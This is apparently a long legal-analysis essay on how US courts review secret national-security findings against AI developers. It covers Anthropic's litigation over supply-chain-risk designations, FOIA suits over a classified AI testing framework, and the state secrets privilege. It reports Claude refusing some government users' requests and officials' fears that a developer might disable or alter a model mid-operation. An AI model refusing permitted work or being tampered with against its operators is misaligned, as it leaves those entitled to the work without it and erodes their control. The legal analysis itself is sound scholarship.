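A company that loses business because of a secret finding can sue without waiting for Congress, and a judge can make the government explain itself within weeks. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked a Department of War decision against Anthropic 17 days after the company filed suit. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a nearly identical decision, made on the same day as the first and for much the same reasons. The government's reasons were public in both cases, so older cases about a wind farm, terrorism lists and TikTok better show what happens when the reasons are secret.

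### How a case proceeds

Suppose the Department of War bars an AI developer from military contracts because a classified NSA test found that the developer's model puts security flaws into the code it writes. The developer has standing to sue because it has lost business, the decision caused the loss, and a court order could reverse the decision. People who are only curious about the test lack standing, although they can request the results under FOIA.

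Most suits against agencies start in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging agency decisions. Congress requires some sensitive cases to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that handled the AT&T dispute.

The agency then files the administrative record, meaning the documents it relied on in making its decision. If any of them contain classified passages, the company gets a version with those passages removed and the judge reads the full version in private. This is called *ex parte* and *in camera* review. Federal judges do not need security clearances, but the company's lawyers do, and even a cleared lawyer usually needs the executive to agree that they need to know the information. Some other democracies appoint a special advocate to argue against the government in the closed part of a case, but American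 civil courts have no regular equivalent.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge reviews whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", and does not decide from scratch whether the model is dangerous. A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges defer more to the executive when it predicts threats to national security, because judges have less information and expertise and because a mistake could lead to deaths. They defer less on what a statute means or whether the government has violated someone's constitutional rights. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred heavily to the government's view of terrorist groups, but said that national security concerns "do not warrant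 abdication of the judicial role".

### The right to see unclassified evidence

The leading case on what evidence a company may see is *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace the Navy used for training. The committee, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects, and neither he nor the committee told Ralls what the evidence was.

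The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government could withhold the classified evidence. The parties settled in 2015, so no court ruled on whether the wind farms were a real threat to the Navy.

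*Ralls* helps a company only to the extent that the evidence against it is unclassified. If the NSA's test is the only evidence against a developer and all of it is classified, the developer might receive little more than a letter announcing the decision. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group on the terrorism list, the D.C. Circuit noted that its earlier terrorism-list rulings had not settled whether a decision may depend critically on secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). It held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness to an Oregon charity, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. But the charity lost on that point because the judges concluded that better procedure would not have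 changed the result.

In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied the same principles to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Department of War had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that Hesai was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the listing, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the case nine days later. The government could have skipped those steps only by showing a particular need for urgency.

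### *TikTok v. Garland*

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department defended it partly with classified evidence, which it gave to the judges but not to TikTok or its lawyers.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on the public record, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) the Supreme Court did the same. The justices relied mainly on the amount of data the app collected on its 170 million American users and on China's legal power to demand data from Chinese companies. They gave weight to the government's predictions about what China might do, and said in a footnote that they had not considered the classified evidence.

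Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was glad the Court had left the secret evidence out. He said that efforts to use such evidence in court raise "obvious constitutional concerns" because a person must normally be able to see the government's evidence to show that it is false. He accepted that there might be a fair way to handle classified material in such cases. His opinion is not binding, and the Court did not hold that secret evidence is forbidden.

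The justices could avoid the question because so much about TikTok was public, including its privacy policy and the relevant Chinese laws. A secret test of an unreleased AI model may have no public counterpart. A judge who refused to read the results would then have almost no basis for upholding the government's decision, so judges would be under more pressure to read them.

### Two designations of Anthropic

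Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formally designated it on 3 March under two statutes. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, in September 2025.

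Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but they differ in ways that affected the outcome.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Similar acts, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
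| Notice before the decision | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in an emergency |
| Where the company sues | District court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Secret evidence | The secretary may withhold the basis for the decision | The judges may read it without the company |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Section 3252 lets the secretary limit disclosure if he finds that revealing the information would be riskier than withholding it. His action is then not subject to review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". The government could read this as barring all court review. A company could reply that the provision covers only bid protests, which are challenges to how an agency awards a contract, and could cite *Ralls* to argue that it does not clearly block constitutional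 claims.

The rules for section 4713 are more explicit. A petition to the D.C. Circuit is the main way to challenge a decision. The government files the unclassified record openly and may give classified material to the judges alone, who must keep it sealed. The judges can look for support for the decision in the whole record, including the classified material.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

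### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive or any of the measures they had taken in response to it. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* did not require the Department of War to buy Claude, and left the department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means.

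On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on nearly all of Anthropic's claims. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic replied with sworn statements from two executives, who said that the company has no access to a model once it is running on the department's systems and that the model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, and that other suppliers could try the same thing,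 the only difference the government could identify being that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was planning sabotage. She read section 3252 as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that officials had broken procedural rules. Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, had written it. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none would.

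Congress had also required him to explain to its committees which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters left this out. Lin counted the omission among the reasons the designation was unlawful, even though no committee had asked for more information. Legislators who cannot get a court to enforce a reporting duty may therefore benefit when a company sues. A judge may count a deficient report against the government's action only when the law makes the report a condition of that action, as section 3252 does. EO 14409 contains no such condition.

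The government's conduct also undermined its case. On 24 February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing the company for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment. She also held that officials had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

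Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the president had no constitutional authority to issue his directive, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April 2026, three judges refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under section 4713 while they considered the case. They accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they gave the financial risk to one company less weight than the risk of having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict,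 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but objected to it using a law against sabotage to settle a contract dispute. Anthropic also argued that no emergency justified skipping the required notice, since the department had told the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

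The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a disagreement about its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges considered it enough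 that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views, and that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process. Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat.

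On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Public reporting up to early December shows no decision.

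For now, the government's win matters more to contractors than Anthropic's does, because an agency that can act under two statutes needs to win under only one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the section 4713 restrictions as binding.

### Why the courts disagreed

Secret evidence does not explain why the cases in California and Washington had different results. In California, the government filed its entire record on the public docket. In Washington, the docket entries up to late August list no classified or sealed filing, and published accounts of the ruling mention no classified evidence.

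The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. It is easier to show that "any person" might "manipulate" a product than that "an adversary" might sabotage it. A court could therefore strike down one designation and uphold the other without contradiction.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because the events were the same. Both courts knew, for example, that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated those refusals as an ordinary problem that Anthropic had helped to fix in a commercial version of the model. The majority in Washington counted refusals by Claude as evidence that the department's worries were reasonable, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved those issues too.

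They also disagreed about whether a hearing could have changed Hegseth's mind. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition quotes the majority as finding that earlier notice "would not have affected" his decision. Lin refused to assume that, and quoted *Hesai* in support. Her view seems stronger on the technical point, because the department's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected before the decision. The majority could answer that Hegseth would have objected to the restrictions anyway.

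There are reasonable arguments for and against judicial deference here. A commander needs to know that a system will work in combat, and a supplier that trains its own limits into a model makes this less certain. Officials are also better placed than judges to decide how much uncertainty the military can tolerate. But the department could have protected itself by ending the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so, so it is harder to see why the department needed to label the company a security risk. Deference is also less justified if the officials with the relevant expertise did not make the assessment.

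### The June 2026 export controls

Judges have even less power to review some other government actions, such as export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, then lifted them on 30 June. Under export law, even sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

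The reasons for the controls remained in dispute after the controls ended. On 3 August, five Democratic senators were still asking officials to explain the policy on limiting access. Controls like these could rest on a capability finding, which Anthropic could answer with its own tests, or on a threat finding drawn from intercepted messages that Anthropic had never seen.

A court might never review the secret evidence behind an export decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company therefore cannot ask a judge to decide whether a decision was arbitrary or whether the record supports it. Agencies usually must consult the public before they make rules, but the Commerce Department does not have to do so for export controls.

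A company subject to export restrictions can still argue that the Commerce Department acted outside its legal powers, but this rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer challenged restrictions that the department had imposed over alleged forced labour. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not let the department restrict exports on human rights grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that, because the Administrative Procedure Act did not apply, the manufacturer had to show an extreme and obvious error, and that it had not done so.

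Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. The June controls came while Anthropic was suing the Department of War, so the company could in principle have claimed retaliation, but it would have needed evidence that Commerce was punishing it for its speech. In the California case, much of the evidence of retaliation came from officials' social media posts and a memo in the public record. A short export order with a classified explanation would give a plaintiff less evidence.

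In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, a company other than Anthropic challenged the controls in court. A customer that loses access to a model can claim a direct injury while the controls are in force. After 30 June, however, an order to lift them would have had no effect, and courts usually dismiss a case once they can no longer provide a remedy. Exceptions include cases about government actions that are likely to recur but end too soon for courts to review them. A plaintiff also cannot recover damages under the APA.

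These rules give the government a reason to prefer export controls when its evidence is weak. If Michael's memo had supported an export order, no court would have asked whether it showed a genuine risk. An export control does not stop an American agency from using a model, but a developer could lose a large share of its customers if foreign users were banned, and it might have no chance to contest the finding behind the ban.

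### Technical findings in court

Judges can often spot a bad reason without understanding the technology. Lin could see, without knowing how Claude works, that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential three days before calling it a risk, and she could tell from the dates that Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result. Checking whether the right official signed an assessment takes even less expertise.

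A secret test is much harder to check. In the earlier example, a developer's model is accused of putting security flaws into code. Suppose the NSA had the model write 1,000 programs and found serious flaws in 30. A judge who read only the report might find that alarming. The developer's lawyers would ask how often other models make such mistakes. If a rival that still has its military contracts produced 35 flawed programs in the same test, the result would be no reason to single out this developer. The lawyers would also ask whether the flaws looked deliberate and whether the testers had told the model to write secure code.

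The judge could ask those questions too, but would have to think of them without help and rely on the agency for the answers. The standard of review makes the judge less likely to ask, because the judge only has to find that the evidence reasonably supports the decision. Thirty flawed programs might meet that standard if nobody points out what is missing.

The California case shows that a court can evaluate a technical claim if the company can see it. Michael's warning that Claude could fail mid-operation did not hold up because two Anthropic executives could answer it directly. If the memo had been classified, Anthropic might have learned only that the department considered its products unsafe. It could have filed a general description of its security, but would not have known which mistake in the memo to correct.

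A judge reviewing a secret test can reduce this disadvantage by ordering an unclassified summary that gives the number of trials, the comparison models and the type of flaw, while the NSA keeps its test problems secret. A cleared lawyer or technical expert could examine the rest if the executive granted access. If the model is already on sale, the company could also repeat the test itself once it knew roughly what the NSA had measured.

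A company that wins on procedure may still gain little. In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the department but did not cancel it, so the company stayed on the list. After such a ruling, an agency can hold the missing hearing, write a fuller explanation and reach the same conclusion from the same secret evidence.

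## Lawsuits to force disclosure, and the state secrets privilege

Anthropic could sue because the government's decision had cost it business. A journalist who only wants to read a test result can sue under FOIA without having lost anything, because the agency's refusal counts as an injury. People harmed by a secret programme can also sue for damages or for an order to stop it. In response, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security.

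### How a FOIA suit runs

An agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the records someone has requested. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can ask for faster treatment by showing that the matter is urgent, and the agency must rule on that request within ten calendar days. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester can sue in federal district court without first appealing within the agency.

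Lawsuits are also slow, because the agency still has to search its files and judges often let it release records in batches. In a suit about troops at polling places, the plaintiff sent its requests in October 2025, and in May 2026 the judge was still setting a schedule for monthly releases (order posted by Democracy Docket, 2026).

For each record it withholds, the agency must name an exemption and explain why it applies. It does this in a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case in which the D.C. Circuit recognised that requesters cannot easily argue about documents they have never seen. An entry usually gives the record's date, type and length, and an official supports the index with a sworn statement.

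The judge then decides afresh whether the exemptions apply. A federal judge in Colorado summarised the usual rules in an opinion published on GovInfo. The agency has to justify its refusal, and courts read the exemptions narrowly. The judge may inspect the disputed records in private. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any non-exempt part it can reasonably separate. With a test report, for example, the NSA might release the date and the model's name but not the test problems.

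### When the record is classified

FOIA's Exemption 1 protects a record only if an executive order authorises secrecy for that kind of information and the record is "in fact properly classified" under the order. Congress added the second condition after *EPA v. Mink* (1973), a case that began in 1971 when Representative Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues tried to get reports about a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court ruled that once an official had classified a document, judges could not review whether the classification was justified. The 1974 amendments to FOIA allowed judges to do so and to read the document in private as part of their review.

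Judges seldom use their power to order a release. The legislators who negotiated the amendments asked courts to give "substantial weight" to agencies' sworn statements. The D.C. Circuit accepts an agency's prediction of harm if it is "logical" or "plausible", the sworn statement is reasonably specific, and nothing in the record contradicts the statement or suggests bad faith. A requester's best chance is therefore usually to find a contradiction, such as an official having described the same document as unclassified.

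### What FOIA leaves out

An agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it has the requested records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the CIA argued that confirming or denying that such records existed would reveal a secret. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency could give this response if it publicly justified its refusal in as much detail as possible.

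A later case involved circumstances similar to those of the AI tests. After Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had attacked it, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2012, because an answer could show whether the NSA had considered flaws in Google's products a threat to government systems. The court relied on a 1959 statute that protects information about the NSA's activities. Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute keeps secret, so the NSA did not have to prove that anything was properly classified.

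The NSA could respond in the same way to a request for its results on OpenAI's Astra. Sam Altman has said publicly that his company submitted the model for review, but courts generally require an official disclosure by the government itself to overcome such a response. In 2013, for example, the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm that it had records on drone strikes, because President Obama and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The White House's statement of 3 December about cryptography would similarly make it hard to deny that an assessment exists, though an agency could still withhold the contents.

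Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's own test results would probably qualify. Government testers' own conclusions are harder to fit under the exemption, unless publishing them would reveal the company's secrets.

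FOIA also does not apply to the president's personal staff, or to White House units whose only function is to advise and assist him, such as the National Security Council. A request to the council for Marco Rubio's memo about Alice Huang would fail, although a copy in the Treasury's files might count as an agency record. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is also part of the Executive Office of the President, but it treats itself as covered and proposed its own rules in March 2026 in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

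It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Force is an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit held that a presidential task force on deregulation was not an agency, even though cabinet members sat on it. If the Force is not an agency either, requesters would have to seek copies of its papers from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

### Protect Democracy's requests

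On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the June export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) requested six categories of records. Three covered the text of the testing framework, the companies involved or considered, and the legal authority for it. The other three covered the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The group did not sue the NSA or CISA, which have leading roles in the testing, and so avoided the 1959 statute.

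A sworn statement by Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at the group, describes how the agencies first responded (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026). ONCD wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply.

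Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it stressed that it "does not seek classified information" and was not asking for the benchmarks or thresholds. It relied on a White House official's remark to Axios, reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The group also pointed out that EO 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified.

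### The argument for speed

The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, with an index of anything withheld, by 30 September. Under the D.C. Circuit's test for faster processing, a requester must show that the subject is a pressing public matter, that delay would harm a significant interest, and that the request concerns federal activity.

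Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gave three reasons for urgency, including a deadline in Congress and the pace of AI development. GOLD EAGLE depends on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. A senior official had said that without them the effort was "fundamentally challenged". Companies also release new models every few weeks or months, and the unpublished rules may be applied again with each release.

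The third reason was that people outside the government had to make decisions without knowing the rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said his legislature was considering AI standards that might overlap with a federal framework no member could read. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said he could estimate the cost of burdensome rules but not of rules he had no way of knowing. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that had challenged the export controls. He said about 100 organisations reportedly had early access to covered models, and that he could not find out whether his competitors were among them.

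Judges in Washington had ordered faster processing before. They set deadlines for records about warrantless wiretapping during congressional hearings, and for records about voting rights enforcement before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired. In February 2026 another judge there partly granted an injunction in a FOIA dispute over the Justice Department's attempts to get voter data, according to *Injunction Request Partially Granted In FOIA Row* (Mealey's, 2026). But such an order does not remove any exemption from disclosure, so if Protect Democracy had won its motion, it might only have received the government's refusal a month earlier.

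### The government's answer

The parties reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny reports that Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories in a joint report to the court on 15 September: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE given to AI companies, the identities of the trusted partners who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. According to the index, none of them sets out GOLD EAGLE's terms.

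Public reporting up to early December shows no ruling on the injunction or any of the exemptions. The agreement may have made the injunction unnecessary. If the parties cannot settle the remaining dispute, the judge will have to consider the three groups of records separately.

The government claims Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven-page framework. The anonymous official's remark contradicts the Exemption 1 claim, but a judge may give little weight to an unnamed source, and an official may have classified the document later. Protect Democracy also created a difficulty for itself, because if the judge finds that the framework is properly classified, the government can say that the group never asked for it. The group could reply that it still wants every unclassified passage.

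The other two grounds look weaker. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. Procedures that officials wrote do not obviously fit that description. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and deliberation, but agencies generally cannot use it to withhold final rules they apply to outsiders. Officials also went through the framework with companies in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so it is hard to call it purely internal.

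The government says it derived the partner names in these 28 records from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. The lists may well deserve protection under Exemption 4. Under EO 14409, however, the government and the developer choose partners together, so Protect Democracy could argue that the final selection is partly the government's own information.

The 24 May draft order on the programmes' legal authority may be the hardest record to obtain, even without a claim of classification, because one ground for withholding it is the presidential communications privilege. The administration used the same privilege in November to withhold its legal memo on the jet that Qatar gave President Trump. According to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*, courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome than the privileges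 for legal advice and deliberation. In a suit over a memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's claims to those two privileges but was still considering its claim to the presidential one.

### What a complete win would reveal

If the judge ordered the release of every page, the public would learn much more about the rules than about the models.

| Record | What release would show | What would stay secret |
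|---|---|---|
| Framework, 7 pages | How developers get a decision on a model, and the terms of government access | The benchmark and the threshold |
| Messages about trusted partners, 46 pages | Who gets early access, and possibly which models the government treated as covered | Test scores and what the models could do |
| Draft order, 7 pages | Part of the discussion about ONCD's legal authority | Legal advice in other documents |

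The partner messages come closest to a capability finding. If a message named a covered model, readers could infer that the government thought the model had advanced cyber capabilities, but not whether the model had barely passed the threshold or could shut down a power grid. No threat findings would come out, and a further request for test results would probably have to go to the NSA.

### *United States v. Reynolds*

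The modern state secrets privilege comes from a plane crash. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to give it to them or even to show it to the judge, so he treated the government as negligent and awarded damages. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed him, and set out how such a claim should work:

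1. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private company cannot claim it.
2. The head of the responsible department must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
4. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the claim. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, however, no amount of need can overcome it.

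In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the government's state secrets claim over an Air Force accident report without reading the report. The Court warned judges not to insist on reading the evidence when the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The widows who had sued over the crash could have questioned the surviving crew instead, but they settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

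The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found it on the internet. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families accused the government of having deceived the Supreme Court, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005. It reasoned that officials in the early Cold War could have feared that even ordinary details about the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy. That is possible, but the courts could not check it in 1953 because no judge had read the report.

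A successful claim of the state secrets privilege removes the secret evidence from the case, and the plaintiff may continue with other available evidence. Courts dismiss the entire case if the parties cannot litigate it without exposing the secret, or if the secret would give the government a valid defence.

### *Zubaydah* and *Fazaga*

The Supreme Court strengthened the government's position twice in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo Bay detainee asked to question two former CIA contractors to get evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. Journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the prison was in Poland. The justices still upheld the privilege, because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation and could damage trust between the CIA and foreign intelligence services.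 Six justices ordered the case dismissed. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented and wrote that the events were no longer secret.

In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California claimed that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets judges examine in private whether some surveillance was lawful, and an appeals court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since the statute does not mention the privilege. It did not decide whether the FBI's claim of privilege was valid or whether the suit could continue without the secret evidence.

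After *Fazaga*, if Congress wants judges to read secret AI test results in a damages case, it should say expressly that the new procedure replaces the privilege. Even then, the government could argue that the privilege rests partly on the Constitution, a question the Court left open.

### Standing to challenge a secret programme

Many plaintiffs lose before the government has to claim the privilege. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. They expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. A future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target, under what law, and whether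 it would succeed. The travel costs did not give them standing either, because they had chosen to spend the money.

Edward Snowden's leaks later that year gave plaintiffs better evidence, but did not always help. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's collection of internet traffic. In 2021 a federal appeals court found enough evidence for a trial on whether the NSA had copied some of Wikimedia's communications. The court still ended the case, because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets about how the programme worked.

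A challenge to EO 14409 itself would face a further problem, because Section 3 gives instructions to agencies and leaves participation by developers voluntary. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by states against an order on postal ballots for a similar reason, holding that the disputed sections required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch", according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). Someone who lost early access to a model because of a decision under the framework would have a better claim than someone who objected to the secrecy.

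### A hospital and a secret finding

In a hypothetical case, the NSA finds in a March test that a model already on sale can break into a common brand of hospital software. The agency classifies the finding and warns nobody. In June, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital for two weeks, and a newspaper later reports that the NSA knew about the danger.

A second hospital that uses the same software but has not been attacked would probably lack standing under *Clapper* to seek a court order requiring the government to disclose such findings. It would have to show that criminals were likely to target it, use this model and succeed before anyone fixed the flaw. The money it had spent on extra security would not help it establish standing unless the risk was already serious enough.

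The first hospital has a real injury, but it must still show that the government's silence caused it, for example by proving that it would have fixed the software if warned. Even if secrecy were not an obstacle, the Federal Tort Claims Act could block the suit. The Act allows some negligence suits against the United States but bars claims over officials' policy judgements, and a decision to keep a flaw secret for intelligence purposes would very likely count as such a judgement.

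If the suit survived that, the hospital would ask for the test report, and the Secretary of War could claim the privilege. The judge would probably accept that the test problems were secret. The newspaper story would not force an official to confirm the finding, because under *Zubaydah* the government can protect a secret that the press has already reported. The NSA might respond to a FOIA request only by refusing to confirm that the test took place.

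The hospital could still prove part of its case without evidence from the government. Its own experts could test the model and show that it breaks into the software, as long as the same version was available. They could not establish what the NSA knew in March, and a negligence claim against the government depends on that.

Suing the developer might work better. If the company had discovered the capability in its own tests, the hospital could demand the results, and the company could not invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold them. The government could join the case and claim the privilege over anything the NSA had told the company, but its claim over the company's own test results would be weaker.

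## Secrecy imposed on developers and researchers

EO 13526 does not cover a company's own findings, so the hospital could demand the developer's test results, and the public heard about the flaws that Claude Mythos found. To keep a company quiet, officials usually need its promise of secrecy, a patent application, a link to nuclear weapons, or a judge's order.

### Promises of secrecy

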